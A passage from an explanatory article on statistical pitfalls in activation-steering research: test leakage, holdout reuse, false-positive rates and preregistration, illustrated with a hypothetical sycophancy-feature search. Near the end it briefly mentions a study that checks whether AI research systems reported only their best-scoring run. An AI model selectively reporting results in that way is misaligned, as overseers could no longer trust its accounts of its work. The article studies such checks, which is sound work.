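*LocUS* follows this pattern. It varies only the coefficient, chooses it on validation data for each combination of method, model and task, and reports the test result at that value. It also splits the 14,042-question benchmark it uses to check for side effects, using one half to help decide which settings are acceptable and the other for the published scores. Without this split, a setting could look harmless because the researchers had selected it for doing little damage on the same questions.

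### How test prompts leak into the search

If some prompts are versions of one another, a random split can put versions of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to keep track of a changing state. They wrote each of 3,782 sequences of moves in three phrasings, which gave 11,346 training examples. If they had set aside a random fifth of those examples for testing, 96% of that fifth would have had another phrasing of the same sequence in the training set. They instead tested on different sequences, with a template that never appeared in training.

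For the flattery experiment, the researcher should likewise group prompts by template and topic before splitting them. "What do you think of my poem?" and "What do you think of my short poem?" belong in the same set.

Even a small overlap between the search and test prompts can make a false positive much more likely. Suppose the 200 test prompts accidentally include the 20 from the search, and the useless winner produces the same eight flattering answers on them as before. It then needs only 20 more from the other 180 prompts to reach the threshold of 28, so its chance of passing rises from 4% to 34%.

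*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, has a partial overlap between its tuning and test questions. Its researchers split the questions into tuning and test halves and kept both answer orders of each question in the same half. But they ran the final tests with different random seeds, and 12% to 15% of the test questions, or about 18 to 22 of the 150 in each test, had also been used in tuning. The paper discloses this overlap, which probably had little effect on the results because the researchers used the tuning questions only to choose one of eight non-zero coefficients for each direction.

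Revising the judge can also leak information from the test set. Suppose a researcher reads the test answers, notices that the judge has missed some subtle compliments and rewrites its instructions. The new judge may be better, but the researcher has fitted it to the test answers, and might not have looked for missed compliments if the feature had passed. Hofman and colleagues count it as leakage to change the metric or tune the model further after seeing the test set. The researcher can avoid this by settling the judge's instructions on validation answers. If the test reveals a serious fault in the judge, the researcher needs new test prompts as well as a new judge.

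### Using the same test prompts again

Suppose the winner fails on the held-out prompts, so the researcher raises the coefficient, tries again on the same 200 prompts, and then switches to the runner-up. Each new intervention depends partly on earlier test results, so the guarantee for a fresh sample no longer applies. Adding prompts until the feature passes causes a similar problem. Confidence sequences can solve that problem, but they don't help when the intervention keeps changing.

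In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a researcher who reuses a held-out set (a holdout). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. Each example's label was randomly −1 or 1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

The simulated researcher looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then checked each one on the held-out set. The researcher kept an attribute if the two correlations had the same sign and both were larger in magnitude than 1/√10,000, or 0.01, the standard deviation of a correlation between pure noise and the label. The researcher then combined the 500 strongest of these attributes into a voting classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the same held-out set but about 50% accurate on fresh data.

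The 13 points came from the useless attributes that survive both checks, about 5% of them, or 500 out of 10,000. Each had to exceed one standard deviation on the held-out set, so the survivors' correlations there average about 0.015. That is too small to notice in any one attribute, but all 500 point to the right answer slightly more often than to the wrong one on these particular examples. The vote therefore has a mean of 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, in the correct direction and a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time.

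An interpretability researcher could repeat this mistake by checking hundreds of features on held-out prompts, combining those that seem to replicate, and reporting the combination's score on the same prompts. Those prompts are no longer held out for the final score because they were used to choose the features, even though each check looks like good practice on its own.

### Ways to reuse a holdout safely

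The simplest remedy is to use new prompts for every round. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this is a problem when data are scarce, because splitting the data across m rounds leaves each with 1/m of it on average. Prompts for steering experiments are usually easy to write or generate, so this matters less here. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and using each as a validation set after its round. The flattery researcher could do the same with five sets of 200 prompts.

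A second approach is to limit what the researcher learns from each test. If a colleague keeps the prompts and reports only whether each intervention passed, three tests can produce at most 2³, or eight, sequences of results. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting to bound the error. The researcher's fourth intervention is one of at most eight that these results could have led to. Dividing the 5% threshold by eight covers all of them and raises the requirement from 28 flattering answers out of 200 to 32.

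If the colleague reports exact counts instead, each test has 201 possible results, so three tests have about eight million possible sequences of results. The same argument then requires 49 flattering answers. This is a worst-case bound, and most researchers wouldn't exploit the exact counts so thoroughly. Reading the test answers reveals even more than the counts do.

The 2015 paper also offers an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the researcher and the held-out data:

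1. The researcher submits a quantity to estimate, such as the average score of an intervention.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

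The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. With enough data, it can accurately answer a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, it kept the researcher from overfitting to the held-out set. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the researcher could still find a good classifier.

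Thresholdout is less suited to a typical steering search. The simulations used 10,000 held-out examples and a threshold of four percentage points. With 200 prompts, a flattery rate of 10% has a standard error of about two points, before the algorithm adds noise. The winners of a large search would also tend to score far better on the search prompts than on the held-out ones, so they would soon exhaust the budget.

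### How much harm reuse does in practice

New test sets provide some of the evidence that reused benchmarks remain fairly reliable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image classifiers on newly collected versions of two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for years. If the competition had mainly produced overfitting, improvements on the old test sets should have brought smaller and smaller improvements on the new ones, but no such pattern appeared. Mania and colleagues mention a similar result for a new test set of handwritten digits.

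The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues cites contests run by Kaggle, a company that hosts data analysis competitions, as clear evidence of overfitting to a reused test set. But according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, using fresh test data from the same source, found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on test data inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 configurations of the same architecture, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. But across three of the benchmarks, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation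 between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The two methods gave the same test accuracy in 41% of runs on one image benchmark and 48% on the other, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration. The ranking of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned on test data.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is often fairly harmless and that researchers should report it openly. For steering, this is reassuring only in some cases. Their 30 configurations differed in quality, so the best one tended to win on any set of data. In a search through thousands of features that mostly do nothing, there may be no best one. A stable ranking also does little to show whether the top feature works at all. The findings apply better to choosing among a few layers and coefficients for a direction that clearly has an effect.

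### How three studies used held-out data

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison in steering. They asked which activations make the best steering directions. One option is the model's activations at the last token of a prompt requesting a behaviour, just before the model answers. Another is the average of its activations over answers that already show the behaviour.

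For their main results, Ye and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and strengths and reported the best score for each option. They used the same questions to choose the settings and to measure success. They then repeated the comparison with five random splits of the questions, choosing the source layer, intervention layer and strength in each split using only the validation questions. The table shows the advantage of last-token directions over answer-based ones, in percentage points of steering success.

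| Model | Settings chosen on the reported questions | Settings chosen on validation questions | Uncertainty interval for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 19.8 | 14.7 to 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 28.7 | 21.9 to 35.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.5 | 28.1 | 20.8 to 34.8 |

The advantage shrank by less than a tenth in each model. Choosing the best settings raises both options' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the inflation. The success rates themselves may be more inflated, and Ye and colleagues warn that these rates could overstate what a single preselected setting would achieve. The five splits reuse one pool of questions, so they test the choice of settings but shouldn't count as five replications.

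Shih and colleagues found similarly little shrinkage when they searched for the connections a model uses to update its stored state. They examined 38 candidate components and chose four connections with the help of two data splits. On those splits, ablating all four connections removed an average of 69.7% of the effect of editing the stored state. They then froze the choice and tested it on eight new splits, where ablation removed an average of 68.4%.

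The same paper also studies function vectors, which are steering directions made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The researchers used 45 prompts to construct each vector, 32 to choose the layer and strength, and 128 for an initial evaluation. For the main comparison, they tested each of two models on 64 prompts from none of these sets. One vector made Qwen2.5-7B turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and the other made Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish.

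Shih and colleagues measured success against a reference intervention that copied in the correct activations at every remaining layer. The vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, so both worked on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The researchers say they selected these settings for their strong effect, and that the experiment tests how steering works when it is effective and doesn't estimate how often it works. Using held-out prompts keeps the two percentages from being inflated, but it doesn't make two successes chosen in this way representative of other tasks.

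In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used held-out prompts from a different source. They studied the realization effect, people's tendency to take different risks after a paper gain or loss than after a settled one. From 756 pairs of prompts, they built a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from open ones. They froze the direction and had another model, DeepSeek, write 40 new pairs, which they checked for overlap with the originals.

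The direction put the two prompts in the right order for 26 of 28 new pairs that described an outcome, and for nine of another 12 pairs that asked for a decision about risk. Guessing would get at least nine of 12 right about 7% of the time, so the second result is only weak evidence.

Walsh and Barkett used these new prompts only to test whether they could read the distinction from the model's activations. They steered on 648 other prompts, also outside the set used to build the direction, and found no reliable effect on the model's bets. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards settled or open outcomes. A successful held-out test therefore supports only the claim it tested, and here the evidence was much stronger for reading the distinction than for controlling the bets.

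### A 5% threshold and a 5% risk

A held-out test at the 5% level limits the chance that a selected intervention with no real effect will pass to 5%, but the share of passing interventions that have no real effect still depends on how many of the interventions tested do have one.

In an earlier example, only one of 1,000 features worked, and it raised flattery from 10% to 20%. In about 95% of such searches, the top feature had no real effect. Suppose 1,000 researchers each run a search like this and test their top feature on 200 new prompts. About 41 of the 950 features with no effect reach the threshold of 28 flattering responses, as do about 49 of the 50 that work. About 45% of the confirmed features therefore have no effect, even though every researcher tested a single fixed feature on unused prompts.

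A stricter threshold solves most of this problem with little downside. If the researchers require 33 flattering answers, about three useless winners and 45 real ones pass, so the false share falls to 6%. When real features are likely to be rare, it makes sense to hold out enough prompts for a threshold well below 5%.

### What held-out prompts leave open

Held-out prompts from the same source can't show whether an intervention works on other kinds of prompts. Braun kept the training and test prompts for each behaviour separate, and says the results measure generalization within the same distribution. A feature could pass on 200 requests for feedback on poems and do nothing when users ask about their business plans. Even an honest attempt to recreate a test set can change its difficulty. The classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* scored 11 to 14 points lower on new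 images, a drop that Fregonara and colleagues attribute largely to differences between the old and new data. The average can also hide many prompts on which steering backfires.

Another direction might do just as well on the same prompts. In the Qwen experiment by Shih and colleagues, a vector built for a different task achieved 67% of the reference effect when scaled to the same length, compared with 54% for the past-tense vector and 18% for a random direction. In Llama, none of the alternatives came close to the past-tense vector. The past-tense vectors for both models had passed on new prompts, so only the comparison with other directions revealed the difference between them. *Playing Devil's Advocate* makes such a comparison during tuning, choosing each coefficient by how far its result was from the average for ten random vectors.

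A held-out test of the winning feature also doesn't show how many other features failed. Readers can trust the held-out estimate without that number, but they need it to judge how often the method finds anything, or how likely a winner was to have a real effect before the test.

Held-out prompts also cannot reveal unpublished studies. If 20 teams each test one useless feature at the threshold of 28, there is a 59% chance that at least one will pass. If only successful teams write papers, readers will see a fixed intervention, a clean split and a significant result, but not the other attempts.

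## Does preregistration help when an experiment can be rerun in minutes?

One researcher can produce as many unreported failures as 20 teams. Suppose the researcher writes a new set of 200 held-out prompts each time a useless feature fails, and reports only the set on which it passes. At the earlier threshold of 28 flattering answers, the feature has about a 20% chance of passing within five sets. Five sets require only 1,000 short answers, which a small model can generate in minutes.

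Researchers use preregistration to prevent this. Before running the test, they write down the hypothesis, the method and the result that would count as a success, and they store a dated copy that they can't change. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to parapsychology, where Martin Johnson introduced it at a new journal in the 1970s to make experiments more rigorous. Preregistration later became common in medicine and psychology, but it is still unusual in AI research.

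### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for studies in which language models act as participants, for example by playing economic games. It asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers, the judge's instructions and the history of pilot tests. A steering study also has to fix the feature, the layer, the coefficient and the random directions. A plan for the flattery experiment might look like this:

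| Item | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steering with feature 21,407 makes the model flatter users more often when they ask for feedback on their writing |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the SAE for layer 16, with a hash of each file |
| Search history | Best of 12 features at six coefficients on 20 prompts, with a log of all 72 tries |
| Intervention | Layer 16, coefficient 6, at every token of the answer |
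| Prompts | 200 from the attached script, using templates that played no part in the search; the random seed is the result of the first national lottery draw after registration |
| Controls | No steering, and 99 random directions of the same length at the same layer and coefficient |
| Outcome | Share of answers that the named judge model marks as flattering under the attached instructions; temperature 0, up to 200 tokens |
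| Pass mark | At least 10 percentage points above no steering, and above all 99 random directions |
| Exclusions | None; empty or garbled answers count as not flattering |
| Stopping rule | One run of all 200 prompts, with no additions |
| If the feature fails | Report the failure and label any further settings exploratory |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any edit to the file changes the code, so a reader can check that they have the same version as the researcher.

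A researcher who writes down a pass mark can calculate how often a useless feature would pass and how often a real effect would be missed. If the mark is a ten-point rise and the unsteered rate is 10%, a useless feature will pass in fewer than one in 1,000 experiments. A feature that adds ten points will pass only about half the time, while one that adds 20 points will nearly always pass. A researcher who cares about ten-point effects should therefore register a lower mark or more prompts. The full test, with all its controls, takes 20,200 answers.

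The plan can include choices that depend on early results, as long as it states the rule for making them. Vaccaro gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. The flattery researcher could register a switch to coefficient 4 if more than 5% of answers to a separate set of pilot prompts are garbled.

### Six predictions about sign errors

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) preregistered a large intervention study, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. Language models doing multi-step mathematics sometimes write the wrong plus or minus sign and then carry out the remaining steps correctly. The researchers looked for the layers that write the sign in five open models, using determinants and integration by parts as tasks. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a steering direction and the pass marks, and kept 2,253 new cases for the tests.

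Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, they committed a plan for each model to git, a system for recording successive versions of files. They did this before computing any held-out result for that model. Each plan made six predictions:

1. The model settles on the wrong sign in its late layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign it writes.
3. One direction separates plus from minus.
4. Removing that direction, or ablating the layers that write it, weakens the wrong sign.
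5. The same signal affects correct answers in a stated way.
6. Steering flips wrong signs, while a random direction of equal size does nothing.

For one model, Phi-4-14B, the last three predictions were that the interventions would have little effect.

| Model | Passed | Missed | Registered mark for signs flipped by steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | at least 5% | 27.3% |
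| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | at least 20% (determinants) | 57.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | at most 10% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | no minimum | 43.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 1 | no minimum | 24.0% |

Of the 29 scored predictions, 23 passed. Agarwal and colleagues call five of the six failures near misses. For example, Mistral settled on the sign late enough in 55.7% of the integration errors, against a threshold of 60%. The third prediction for Qwen failed outright because the direction ordered plus and minus cases the wrong way round at both registered layers. The third prediction for Gemma failed in much the same way but counts as a near miss, so the number of passes is more informative than the near-miss label.

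A stricter reader could lower the total slightly, to 21 out of 28, by leaving out Llama's steering test and counting Phi's first prediction as a failure. The Llama test was not in the original plan, and the researchers label it exploratory. The Phi prediction passed under a registered rule that pooled the two tasks, although one task reached 92.2%, below its own pass mark of 95%. There are 29 scores instead of 30 because the researchers withdrew the pass mark for Gemma's fifth prediction before measuring it.

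The total also counts easy and hard predictions equally. The predictions for Llama and Qwen required only that steering shift the model's preference away from the sign it had written, with larger shifts at higher strengths, while the control stayed flat. The prediction for Mistral also required steering to flip a fifth of the signs. Phi's result is perhaps the most useful, because the researchers had predicted that steering would fail and had specified how small the effect would have to be. Without that prediction, the failure would be easy to dismiss as the result of a badly chosen coefficient.

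The plan for Gemma named layers 55 and 58, but the main Gemma results use layers 58 and 60. In the main text, Agarwal and colleagues describe the second pair as fixed on the discovery data, but in an appendix they write that they identified it using the held-out data. If the appendix is right, they chose the layers partly on the data used to test them, which would make those results exploratory.

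### Stopping when a condition fails

Researchers can also specify in a plan when an experiment should not go ahead. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked whether a change to the activations that turns "next" into "previous" for numbers would do the same for letters. The question makes sense only if the model can do both tasks unaided. In a preliminary screen of Qwen2.5-7B, only 11 of 36 combinations passed, so Shan stopped before the planned causal stage.

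For a redesigned experiment, Shan fixed 36 candidate transfers, the controls and the rule for choosing layers. Five candidates passed on the first set of prompts and three on the second, but only one passed on both. Of the four that passed only on the first set, two failed the accuracy condition on the second and two were not significant after correction for multiple tests. A researcher with only one set of prompts could have reported five successes or three, depending on the set.

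Shan kept the candidates that never reached the causal test in the correction, giving each a p-value of 1. The correction used the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by one less than that number, and so on. The successful candidate's p-value of 0.0002 was the second smallest, and the correction raised it to 0.007.

Some plans also specify how researchers will describe a failure. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set out a claim for each possible outcome before collecting the data. All three tests in the first stage failed, and each failure determined the next step. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate verdict, "unscoreable", for predictions whose measuring instrument or intervention fails a validity check. It also trained models with three more random seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.

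A prediction is more informative if it comes with a probability. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists 14 predictions with the researchers' prior confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. A team studying a maze-solving network did this less formally, with each member recording predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. Before publishing their results, they invited readers to make predictions too, such as the chance that patching activations could cut the network's success at finding cheese by 50%, 70%, 90% or 99%. They also promised to publish whatever they found. Recorded predictions show who was surprised, but they do little to prevent selective reporting unless the analysis is also fixed in advance.

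### Does a low cost make registration pointless?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran experiments on language models cheaply and in minutes. Vaccaro quotes them as doubting that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

Their own work shows why this objection is serious. In one experiment, they asked a model whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated the experiment in ten languages, with ten alternative scenarios, and with ten more scenarios that a model had designed to produce different answers. Anyone who distrusts the original wording can try another, which is seldom practical with human participants.

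Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments take little time or money to run, because nothing else discourages a long private search. To show what such a search could achieve, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The results ranged from below zero to above 1, on a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

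Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets others repeat the chosen experiment but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. Other researchers could search for settings that break the result, but that would take time and compute, and they may not know where to look. The original researcher already knows what they tried and can record it with little effort.

Psychology provides some evidence that registration works. Vaccaro cites a project in which 97% of the original studies were statistically significant but only 36% of the replications were. Preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But Hofman and colleagues point out that careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, so registration may not have caused the whole difference.

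### A trial with six students

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use a short preregistration form. In 90-minute sessions, the students built models to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. They could choose from 12 measures of depression and 24 predictors.

The form had two parts. Before training, the students registered the outcome, how they would handle the data and how they would measure success. Before testing, they registered the final model and any changes to the first part. This split would suit a steering study. The researcher could register the behaviour and the judge before searching for a feature, layer and coefficient, then register the chosen ones before the held-out test.

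Several students found it hard to commit to one option. Some needed reminders to choose between predicting a category and predicting a number, and the researchers think these students would otherwise have tried both and chosen based on the training results. One student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average and later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan.

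Five of the six students thought the form was valuable, and four said it would reduce the machine-learning equivalent of p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant). But when asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three students, including two who had praised the form, described steps that reused the test data.

The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers were present to give reminders, so it can't show that the form reduces false results. It does suggest that filling in a form is not enough to teach people why they should use the test data only once. In a steering study, having a colleague hold the test prompts until the plan is final would be a better safeguard than the researcher's promise not to look at them.

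### When exploration is the work

Many interpretability projects begin with curiosity about a model rather than with a hypothesis. Søgaard and colleagues, who present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, worry that registration could be treated as a sign of quality, and that supervisors might then steer students towards safe experiments with expected results.

Søgaard and colleagues also describe two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect one training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that another technique is better and reports that result, but claims she expected it all along. Bob keeps trying datasets until his favourite wins. Ann's result is more useful than Bob's, even though she misreports her hypothesis. A system that punished every change of hypothesis might lead more researchers to do what Bob did, so Søgaard and colleagues want researchers to be able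 to reclassify a registered study as exploratory.

Most advocates of registration already accept this. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and say they have often departed from their own plans and reported the changes. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated methods for explaining neurons, lists the analyses that were not preregistered. One of them concerns an overlap between training and test data that the researchers noticed while copying another team's sampling method. The flattery researcher can likewise search thousands of features without a plan and register only the final test.

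### Private pilots and commit dates

A harder problem is that the researcher may have run the experiment before registering it. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates looking at all his patients, registering only the hypothesis that fits them, and then testing it on the same patients. This can work even better in a steering experiment, because if the plan lists the exact prompts and the temperature is zero, a private run gives the same result as the registered one, apart from small rounding differences.

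Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and to declare that they haven't begun collecting data. Researchers can lie, though a false declaration is riskier than saying nothing, and even honest researchers may forget a quick test they ran three weeks earlier.

A date in a private repository proves little even about the plan itself. Git takes a commit's date from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set it to any value. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but a reader still needs independent evidence of when that was. Some papers disclose this weakness. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second and states that no outside party recorded it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) describes its preregistrations as local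 records. Such records can help honest researchers remember what they planned, but they offer little assurance to a reader who doubts the researchers.

### When the plan fixes a bad measure

Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can follow a preregistered plan perfectly and still use a poor measure. In their example, a model predicts how many times people will share a social media post. It is almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will be shared at least ten times, mainly because so few posts are, but it explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher who had registered the first measure would have met the registered goal with a misleading result.

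The flattery researcher could make a similar mistake by registering a judge that counts ordinary politeness as flattery. If they discover the fault after the test, they should report both the registered score and the corrected score, label the corrected one as exploratory, and explain the problem.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What a researcher could still do |
|---|---|---|
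| Registration with a third party | Changing or backdating the plan | Run the test privately first, or register several plans and reveal one |
| Prompts generated after the lock | Registering a test they already know will pass | Register several plans, or use a poor measure |
| Replication by an outside team | Reporting a lucky run or a coding error | Persuade the other team to use the same poor measure |
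| A full log of runs | Understating the number of tries | Run some tries on another machine |

Third-party registration is easy, since public platforms date each plan automatically. But these platforms also let researchers keep plans private. Someone could register a separate plan for each of 20 useless features and reveal only the plan for one that passed its test by chance. Platforms could prevent this by making every plan public after a fixed time.

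Generating the prompts after the plan is locked addresses the problem of private pilot runs. In the specimen plan, the researcher fixes the script and the lottery supplies the seed, so nobody can know the 200 prompts in advance or replace an unlucky set. The researcher can still run the script with other seeds beforehand. This is a legitimate way to get a fair idea of whether the feature works, but it doesn't let them choose prompts that happen to give a favorable result.

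A full log helps show what was tried before the test. One of the students in the trial by Hofman and colleagues proposed recording and dating every action automatically. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, gave a language model each finished paper along with the code and logs of every attempted experiment, to check whether the system had reported only the run with the best test score. A paper alone would rarely contain enough information for that check.

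Outside replication is the most convincing remedy, because the second team has no reason to protect the first result and may find coding errors. *The Story is Not the Science* includes ten replication tasks based on well-known interpretability results, and its automated evaluator reads a study's report and runs its code. Shan repeated the successful test with different software and got the same 12 estimates and p-values, which made a software error less likely. But the repeat used the same model and no new data, and Shan says it doesn't replace replication by an independent group.

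For a steering claim, a good minimum would be a public plan with prompts generated after the plan is locked, since this takes little more effort than the test itself. If the claim matters enough for others to rely on it, a second team should repeat the 20,200-answer test with prompts it generates itself.

### What registration adds to held-out prompts

Held-out prompts keep the search from inflating the test score, but researchers can still choose how to score the answers unless a registered plan commits them to one method. With a choice of two judges and the option to drop garbled answers, there are four ways to score the same 200 answers. If a useless feature has a 4.3% chance of passing under each, its chance of passing under at least one could be as high as 17%.

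The plan also limits the number of tests. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers who each test the winner of a search once, 45% of the successes were false. If everyone can privately try up to five sets of prompts, about 187 useless features and all 50 real ones pass, so 79% of the successes are false. Registering a single test brings that share back to 45% but can't lower it further. Registration also can't establish that the feature works on other kinds of prompts, or that the model uses it to represent flattery.

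Readers could also use a public registry to estimate how rare real features are. If all 1,000 plans and their results were visible, readers would know that 90 features, or 9%, had passed. With the earlier formula for turning a success rate into a base rate, they could estimate that only about 5% of the 1,000 features really work. They couldn't make that estimate from the 90 successes alone.
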